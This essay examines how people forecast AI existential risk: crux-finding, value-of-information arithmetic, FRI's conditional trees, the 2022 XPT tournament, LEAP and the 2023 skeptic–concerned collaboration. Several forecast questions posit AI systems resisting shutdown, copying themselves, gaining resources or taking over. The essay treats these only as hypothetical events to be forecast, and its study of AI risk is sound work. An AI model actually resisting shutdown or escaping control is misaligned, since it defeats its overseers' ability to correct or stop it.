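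CFAR admits that it hasn't quite worked out how people find cruxes, and it offers no experimental evidence that the method works. One commenter on *Double Crux* suspected that people benefit mainly from having a goal other than winning, and little from the crux itself. An experiment could test this by having some pairs search for cruxes while others just explain their beliefs without trying to win.

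A perfect double crux would also be rare. If two people were certain that uniforms are worthwhile if the statement is true and worthless if it is false, they would have nothing else to argue about. CFAR recognises that someone may instead have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough to sustain it. No single answer will then change that person's mind, though each may shift their confidence, and they would need numbers to say by how much.

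### The arithmetic of changing your mind

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, developed a numerical version. Write $U$ for the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and $C$ for a possible crux that will have an answer sooner. As with the skeptic and the inspectors, a person's current probability must equal the weighted average of their conditional forecasts:

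$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U \mid \neg C),$$

where $\neg C$ means that the crux doesn't happen.

FRI's report on the collaboration, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, illustrates this with two people. A concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some crux a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% gives a different crux a 20% chance. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if that crux happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Each crux is roughly as informative as the best question for a typical member of that person's camp.

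The concerned person would move 18.8 points if the crux happened and 4.7 if it didn't, so their expected movement is

$$0.2 \times 18.8 + 0.8 \times 4.7 \approx 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

For the skeptic it is

$$0.2 \times 2.37 + 0.8 \times 0.59 \approx 0.9 \text{ points}.$$

In both cases the possible rise and the possible fall are equal once each is weighted by its probability. If the concerned person expected their estimate to fall on average, they should lower it today.

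The same rule limits how likely a skeptic can think they are to see alarming evidence. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect, with more than a 10% chance, to see evidence that would raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A skeptic who says that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would alarm them may simply be consistent.

### Why the most frightening event may be a poor crux

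Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flag" for an event that would greatly increase someone's estimate, however unlikely the event is. One of their examples is a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing at least $1 billion of damage, and the second killing at least 100,000 or doing at least $10 billion of damage. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if the disasters happened, but gave them only about a 0.25% chance. Someone with those figures would expect their estimate to move by about 0.006 percentage points on average.

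A government planning for emergencies should still know which events would alarm the skeptics. But two people who hope to settle their argument by 2030 shouldn't pick this question, because no such event will probably happen by then, and its absence would barely change either person's mind.

A likely event can be just as useless. In the project's data, held in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of deadly and expensive cyberattacks that rely on AI at 15%. Eve's estimate of catastrophe would still be 3% if the attacks happened, so the question was useless as a crux for Eve.

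### Value of information

Percentage points can be misleading when probabilities are small. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, while a move from 15% to 18% increases it by only a fifth. FRI therefore uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The value of information (VOI) of a crux is the improvement a person can expect in their log score on $U$ if they learn the answer to $C$:

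$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the score that someone who believes $p$ would expect to lose by reporting $q$ instead. FRI uses base-10 logarithms.

A person at 1% has less to learn than a person at 25%, since they are already fairly sure what will happen. To compare them, FRI divides each VOI by the largest value possible for that person, which is the value of a crystal ball that answers $U$ itself. The result is the "percent of maximum". For the two people above, it works out like this:

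| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Expected movement | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Largest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The skeptic moves only an eighth as far in points, but the skeptic's crux removes a larger share of their uncertainty. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe will care more about the points. The share of uncertainty removed is better for judging whether a question addresses what a particular person is unsure about.

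### When does a crux bring people together?

A question can move two people a long way and leave them just as far apart. Suppose they give these figures:

| | Worried person | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 60% | 20% | |
| Risk if it happens | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |
| Risk now | 22% | 1% | 21 points |

An onlooker who gives the crux a 40% chance expects a gap of

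$$0.4 \times 27 + 0.6 \times 9.5 = 16.5 \text{ points},$$

so the question should bring them closer. The worried person also expects the gap to shrink, to 20 points, because they expect the skeptic's estimate to rise to 2% on average. The skeptic expects a gap of 13 points, because they expect the worried person's estimate to fall to 14%. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people in this position have an opportunity to bet on which of them will be more surprised.

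Now suppose that both give the crux the same probability, $p$. Write $a_1$ and $a_0$ for the worried person's risk if the crux happens and if it doesn't, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ for the skeptic's. Then

$$\big|\,p(a_1 - b_1) + (1-p)(a_0 - b_0)\,\big| \;\le\; p\,|a_1 - b_1| + (1-p)\,|a_0 - b_0|.$$

The left side is the gap today and the right side is the gap they expect later, so the expected gap can't be smaller than the present one. The two are equal if the same person would be more worried whatever the answer, and the expected gap is larger if the answer would change which person is more worried. In the example, if both people gave the crux 40%, their current estimates would be 18% and 1.5%, so the gap would be 16.5 points both now and in expectation.

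So people can expect to converge only if they disagree about the crux itself. CFAR's rule that both partners must disagree about the second statement has the same effect. Two people who agree that a company will probably automate its research by 2030, and disagree only about what happens afterwards, can't expect their views to converge if the automation happens.

Two people can disagree about a crux and still end up further apart once they know the answer. In the example, the event would alarm both people and the worried person thinks it more likely, so whichever of them turns out to be wrong will move towards the other. Rosenberg and colleagues give a contrasting case, a question about whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers will say by 2030 that their estimates of catastrophe have halved. A concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30% and gave this good news a 20%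 chance. Riley would fall to 15% if it came and rise to about 34% if it didn't. A skeptic, Claire, gave the good news a 1% chance and would keep a risk estimate of 0.0000001% either way. If Claire is right that the news is unlikely, Riley will probably become more worried while Claire's estimate stays the same. FRI's way of combining their probabilities gives the news about a 5% chance, so the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

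### FRI's measure of disagreement

FRI calls the expected reduction in disagreement the value of discrimination (VOD). A crux with a positive VOD is *convergent*, and one with a negative VOD is *divergent*. The exact measure differs from the onlooker's calculation in two ways.

It doesn't measure disagreement in percentage points. It adds what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's view if the other were right:

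$$G(a,b) = D(a\,\|\,b) + D(b\,\|\,a)$$

$$\text{VOD} = G_{\text{now}} - \big[\,w\,G_{\text{yes}} + (1-w)\,G_{\text{no}}\,\big]$$

FRI calculates the weight $w$ by converting the two people's probabilities for the crux to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. In the example, 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1 and 20% is 0.25 to 1, so the combined odds are about 0.61 to 1, or 38%. With that weight, the expected gap is 16.1 points, rather than the 16.5 given by a simple average of the two probabilities.

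Measured by $G$, the disagreement falls from 0.304 to 0.196. Dividing the VOD by the original disagreement gives the VOD's percent of maximum, about 35%. The gap in points shrinks by only 23%, so the two percentages aren't interchangeable. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have mixed them up. For one pair, they describe the 5.35% reduction from their best convergent crux as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but averaging that pair's gaps directly gives about 21.7.

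The limit also holds for FRI's measure, VOD, and can be slightly stricter there. If both people in the example gave the crux a 40% probability, the expected gap in points would stay the same, but the VOD would be about −0.009, so the question would be very slightly divergent.

### Conditional trees

These measures can only rank questions that someone has already thought of. To generate questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named an event that could happen by about 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. They gave a new probability assuming the event had happened, then repeated the exercise for later dates such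 as 2050 and 2070. The answers form a tree that branches at each event, with a different risk of extinction at the end of each branch.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. The researchers compared some of the new questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions about 2030, the new ones scored nine times as high on average for percent of maximum value of information (VOI). But the sites weren't trying to write informative questions, and with so few forecasters, one person's opinion could affect a score a lot.

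One popular question concerned Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of a pass at 40–50%, but the answer would hardly have changed their estimates of extinction risk. The best of the new questions about 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, superforecasters said this would make extinction about 13 times as likely, and experts said about twice as likely. But much of this question's score came from one person's strong opinion.

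The method took a lot of work, and interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events. The writers sometimes changed a question to make a "yes" more likely. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the best questions to the public, along with the question about extinction.

A tree that suits one person may not suit another. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the hypothetical example of Arjun, who thinks in terms of "institutional competence", and Bernice, who judges a government's effectiveness in each crisis separately. Arjun may see two questions about different crises as nearly the same, while Bernice may consider both essential. The post suggests that people make forecasts on each other's trees. An AI safety researcher who tried this with a slow-adoption skeptic's tree might find several questions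 about business customers they had never considered.

The post also describes a small 2023 contest in which people judged crux questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than questions from human participants. Current models are far more capable, so writing candidate questions may no longer be the part that takes the most work.

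### Weak points in the numbers

The results depend on the forecasts, and people have little practice with probabilities as small as the skeptics'. FRI's logarithms make errors in these small probabilities matter more. Suppose the skeptic in the worked example had said 0.05% instead of 0.5% for the risk if the crux doesn't happen. Few people could say which figure better describes their belief. The gap in percentage points would still be expected to fall by about 23%, but the percent of maximum VOD would drop from 35% to 25%. It seems wise to calculate both measures and to distrust any ranking of cruxes that depends on the exact value of a tiny probability.

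People also give conditional forecasts that contradict their overall estimate, like the skeptic who said 0.1% when her own forecasts about the inspectors implied 2%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this kind of mistake at first, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students did with heart attacks. A survey program can ask people to correct inconsistent numbers, but the corrected ones may still be wrong.

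*The promise of conditional forecasting* treats some inconsistencies as useful. If an expert forecasts 10% and then gives conditional forecasts that imply 13%, thinking about the crux may have taught them something. This interpretation is reasonable when the expert has thought carefully, but a typing error would look equally informative.

A conditional forecast also mixes what an event would cause with what it would reveal. Someone who thinks strict AI laws would help might still say that their passage by 2030 would make them *more* worried, because they expect governments to pass such laws only after something alarming has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues' question could be read either way, and they judged from participants' explanations that most had considered what the event would reveal. That reading is right for someone who wants to know how their beliefs should change, but a legislator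 deciding how to vote needs a separate forecast of what the law itself would do.

Finally, a question may fail to capture the idea behind it. Both camps in the 2023 collaboration thought instrumental convergence was important. FRI asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models by 2030, but the answer would not have changed either camp's median estimate. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and a skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed one.

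Two people can also read the same words and imagine different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic pictures a harmless program that only technically meets the definition. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers tried to think of cases in which a question would resolve "yes" even though the intended event hadn't happened, or "no" even though it had. The two opponents could do this together before they give any probabilities. If the skeptic can describe a "yes" that wouldn't worry them at all, the two should rewrite the question.

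## Did a forecasting tournament bring experts and superforecasters together?

People can agree on exactly what a question means and still answer it very differently. Before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, FRI spent about six months on definitions and gave forecasters roughly three pages on what would count as a catastrophe caused by AI. The organisers expected participants to reach similar probabilities after months of argument. But Avital Morris and FRI wrote afterwards that on the most divisive questions, such as extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

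### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October. Bridget Williams and FRI count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

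1. Each person made forecasts and gave reasons before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Everyone forecast the chance of catastrophe and of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They argued in writing on an online platform, producing more than five million words.

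To encourage persuasive reasons, FRI paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. To encourage accuracy on the short-range questions, it set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule charges forecasters their squared error. Someone who believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$ expects to pay

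$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$.

Such a bonus doesn't work for forecasts about 2100, since few people today care about winning $10 then. FRI therefore also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say about the distant risks, and rewarded those who came close, a method called reciprocal scoring. The figures FRI usually quotes, including those below, are participants' own beliefs, for which FRI offered no reward.

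### Forecasts for 2100

These were the median forecasts at the end of the tournament:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other natural causes lead to human extinction | 0.004% | About the same |

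The two groups agreed about natural causes, so experts don't give higher estimates for every risk. Scientists have a long record of asteroid strikes to work from but no record of AI catastrophes.

At the first stage, before anyone had argued, the AI experts' median for extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to about 8. The superforecasters' median also fell, moving further from the experts' original estimate.

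Persuasion may explain little of even the experts' shift. Karger said that the change was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but teammates influence one another, and AI safety was in the news at the time. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thought that those who left would not have changed their minds much, but called the dropout rate a big problem for measuring changes in belief. The tournament's report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

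Karger read the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress. Other participants changed a forecast when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

The two groups disagreed less about the technology than about its consequences. FRI defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities. Experts expected it in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave only 2–3%. Participants who worried less about AI tended to think people would make it safe or decline to use risky systems. Many of them would probably have accepted the first step of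 the four-step scenario and rejected the later ones.

### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. FRI scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that experts in the relevant field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

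Individual participants still failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

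| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In 2022, the median expert expected an AI gold medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected one in 2035, but it happened in 2025.

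The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Errors like these probably help explain why the two groups' overall scores were level.

### Why didn't the scores settle the argument about 2100?

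Experts gave each of the four AI results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. But when FRI compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various long-range risks, the correlations were all close to zero, so the experts' higher probabilities for these results give little reason to prefer their 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

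One reason is that people who disagreed about 2100 often made similar forecasts for the next few years. Karger compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found little difference in their median short-range forecasts. An outcome that both camps expected can't show which is right, just as a crux can't when both people think it equally likely. Morris and FRI concluded that at least some of their questions had failed as early warnings.

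The accuracy scores also covered subjects that have little to do with AI, such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Someone could score well on these without knowing anything about whether an AI system will have unintended goals.

Even perfect forecasts of AI progress would leave much of the dispute unresolved, because the two groups also disagreed about what would follow from that progress. On a separate survey question, superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median chance of 0.225%. This rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would arrive by 2070. That is still only a third of the AI experts' figure, which didn't assume AGI would arrive. The Olympiad result should therefore worry superforecasters whose low estimates depended on slow progress, but it need not much worry those who expect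 people to control whatever they build.

### Who took part?

FRI recruited partly through its own professional contacts and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% may therefore partly reflect which experts FRI invited.

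Karger accepts that this was a "convenience sample", and would rather have drawn experts from a defined population, as surveys of published AI researchers do. But he pointed out to Rodriguez that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join, which would make the 3% too low. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters' 0.38% may be too high.

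He was also reassured that earlier surveys of experts had produced similar numbers. This is only mild reassurance, because worried experts may also have been more willing to answer those surveys.

### Does the wording decide the number?

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median chance of 2%. It then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up, FRI removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Respondents may not have understood how small one in 30 million is, or may only have meant "very unlikely".

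When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, so the effect would probably be smaller, but even a hundredth of it would be very large. That seems a good reason to distrust the exact level of either figure. But the two groups answered the same questions and agreed on 0.004% for natural causes, so wording alone seems a poor explanation for the gap between them.

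FRI has responded by studying how people estimate rare events whose frequency is known. Karger demonstrated the approach on Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. The right answer was around one in 50,000. The hint improved her guess, but nobody can check in the same way whether it would improve a forecast of extinction.

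In the meantime, Karger recommends running any calculation with both groups' figures. If 0.3% and 3% lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter much who is right.

### Can anyone be paid to be right about 2100?

Reciprocal scoring is FRI's reply to people who say that forecasters have no reason to try hard on distant questions. Karger and his colleagues tested it on 1,500 members of the public. They offered one group no reward for accuracy, paid a second for predicting what would happen, and paid a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first.

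That experiment used short-range questions, on which superforecasters have a good record. On questions about 2100, a participant who thinks superforecasters underestimate AI would earn more by repeating their underestimate than by correcting it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an earlier proposal for using the method, acknowledged that the gains in knowledge might not extend beyond one to five years. Reciprocal scoring probably makes people think harder about what well-informed forecasters believe, which is useful, but it can't reveal an error those forecasters share.

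Other critics said that the two groups had barely engaged with each other's arguments about AI, and FRI tested this in its 2023 collaboration.

### Experts and superforecasters since 2025

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to last three years. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of more than 300 experts, including top computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69% of forecasts and predicted less progress in 26%. For example, experts predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while superforecasters predicted 8%.

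By the spring of 2026, most of that caution had gone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI reports that superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 and experts in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. Both groups also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups halved without a tournament, perhaps because both had watched the same AI systems improve.

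Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In 2025, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them that September, found by AI agents. In February 2026, superforecasters predicted that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill, by 2028, while experts predicted 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of the forecasters who gave early dates thought a win would prove little, because the test has many questions about sport, weather and financial data. Later that year, FRI announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

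Wording has also caused problems in LEAP. FRI asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But panellists had forecast a share of votes, which is different from a probability. A pollster, for example, can be almost certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote. FRI corrected the report after readers complained.

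LEAP also doesn't show that the dispute of 2022 is over. It recruited a different mix of experts, and most of its questions concern progress and adoption, on which the XPT's two groups were already fairly close. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) addresses the original dispute more directly. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. FRI's summary gives no matching figures for superforecasters. Superforecasters could easily expect a deadly accident at a power station and still think, as most did in 2022, that people would respond before anything far worse happened.

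## What happened when AI-risk skeptics and worried experts worked together?

In July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that the 2022 tournament had changed so few minds because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was probably too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to make the case himself, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had nearly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was mostly hype. Damien Laird had complained in March that team members seemed to comment less as the tournament went on.

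Rosenberg and colleagues quote all three. By the time Alexander wrote, FRI had already tried the obvious remedy. In April and May 2023, it had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks on that one subject. The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The two sides had spent too little time together, or didn't understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
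3. They expected different things to happen later.
4. They disagreed about matters beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### How the eight weeks worked

FRI recruited eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. To find eleven concerned participants, FRI first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely. It chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The published report uses aliases that begin with a letter from A to K for skeptics and from P to Z for concerned participants.

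The skeptics prepared by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other work on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any similar effort to teach the concerned group the skeptics' arguments. The project was therefore a better test of the complaint that superforecasters hadn't heard the case for worry than of the complaint that worried experts rarely talk to anyone who disagrees.

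Most of the arguing took place in writing on an online forum, where moderators started threads and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week and let them choose how much to work. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

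The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned roughly eleven of the best into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each, for a total of 33 quick questions. FRI chose four more for careful wording and about an hour's thought.

### Who changed their estimate, and why?

These were the participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

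| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The two groups' medians moved towards each other, but only because of two people. One concerned participant, who was the group's median both times, went from 25% to 20%. If that person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would have too. The skeptics' median rose because one skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, although their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

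Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and many people were taking the risk seriously for the first time. The group's median participant said the reaction had exceeded their fairly high expectations. Another halved their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had just signed a public statement about the danger. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they now considered fairly likely in at least the United States and the European Union.

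The other three are harder to classify. One went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that early humans' effect on related species was less bleak than expected. Another went from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without promptly killing everyone, a change they credited to the forum and the quick questions. The last gave no reason.

Events outside the project also changed these people's minds more than they had predicted. FRI asked participants what their estimates would be if the US government adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, and what they would be if it did not. The median concerned participant said 20% if it did and about 23% if it did not. Yet one concerned participant cut their estimate by 30 points before any such law had passed, partly because of a change in public attitudes. The search for cruxes depends on people's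 guesses about what would persuade them, and those guesses may not be very reliable.

Some skeptics changed their estimates because of the exercise itself. One said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that if they expected their forecast to rise, it should already be higher. They raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic", to one in a million. Another lowered their estimate after working out that the definition of economic collapse implied the death of at least 85% of the population. A third, who had already cut their estimate, doubled it on seeing that most people's were higher.

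Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their probability. Only about a third of the scientists who answered Isch and colleagues reported a change of belief, but a probability can show a shift too small for a scientist to mention. FRI had the advantage of recording everyone's beliefs before and after, instead of relying on their memories.

Disagreement about whether a few people would survive doesn't explain the remaining gap. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%.

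### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics and concerned participants described the skeptics' case in similar terms, which were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. They also largely agreed on the best arguments for worry, which were that progress is fast, that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented, that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and that companies have reasons to be careless.

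Blake, a skeptic, went further and wrote in character as a concerned participant, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to answer the argument about instrumental convergence. This was close to an entry in an ideological Turing test, but no concerned participant had to tell it apart from what concerned participants had written, so nobody knows whether Blake would have passed.

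The researchers compared the lists themselves and concluded that both groups understood each other's views well. This is a weaker check than a scored test, because someone who has spent eight weeks reading opponents' posts can write "alignment is a hard problem" without knowing why the opponents believe it, and a researcher looking for matching themes will count it as a match. FRI didn't ask participants whether the other side understood them, though some said without being asked that it didn't. Six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the skeptics as a group, and three said they were dissatisfied. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was not.

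The lists also differ. Two of the skeptics' own arguments are missing from the researchers' list of what concerned participants attributed to skeptics: that nobody has good evidence that AI systems would *want* to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Several concerned participants did mention delays in their individual answers, so not all of them missed the second argument. But Rosenberg and colleagues later name AI systems' goals and the speed of progress as two main sources of the long-run disagreement, so both omissions matter. The skeptics' version of the concerned case, in turn, has no equivalent of one concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right.

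FRI could still run a scored test with the answers it has, by asking new judges from each camp to pick out the genuine ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the complaint "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. Thirty or eighty hours is far more than anyone spent on AI in the tournament's crowded programme, yet it produced almost no agreement. Lack of time therefore can't explain much of the gap, though a subtler misunderstanding could still explain some of it.

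### Which events by 2030 would matter?

If people disagreed about 2100 mainly because they expected different things by 2030, they should largely agree once they assume that a particular event has happened. They mostly didn't. This table gives the median answers to some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
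|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
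| The US government requires tests before AI systems go into use | 10% | 0.1% | 80% | 21% |

In both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics would become much more worried if superforecasters did. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not change their estimate at all if those researchers became less worried. Gus wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me," and didn't see why researchers who had failed to convince him now should influence him later. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants expected people whose judgment they trusted to have a good reason for changing their minds, and weren't planning to copy their peers.

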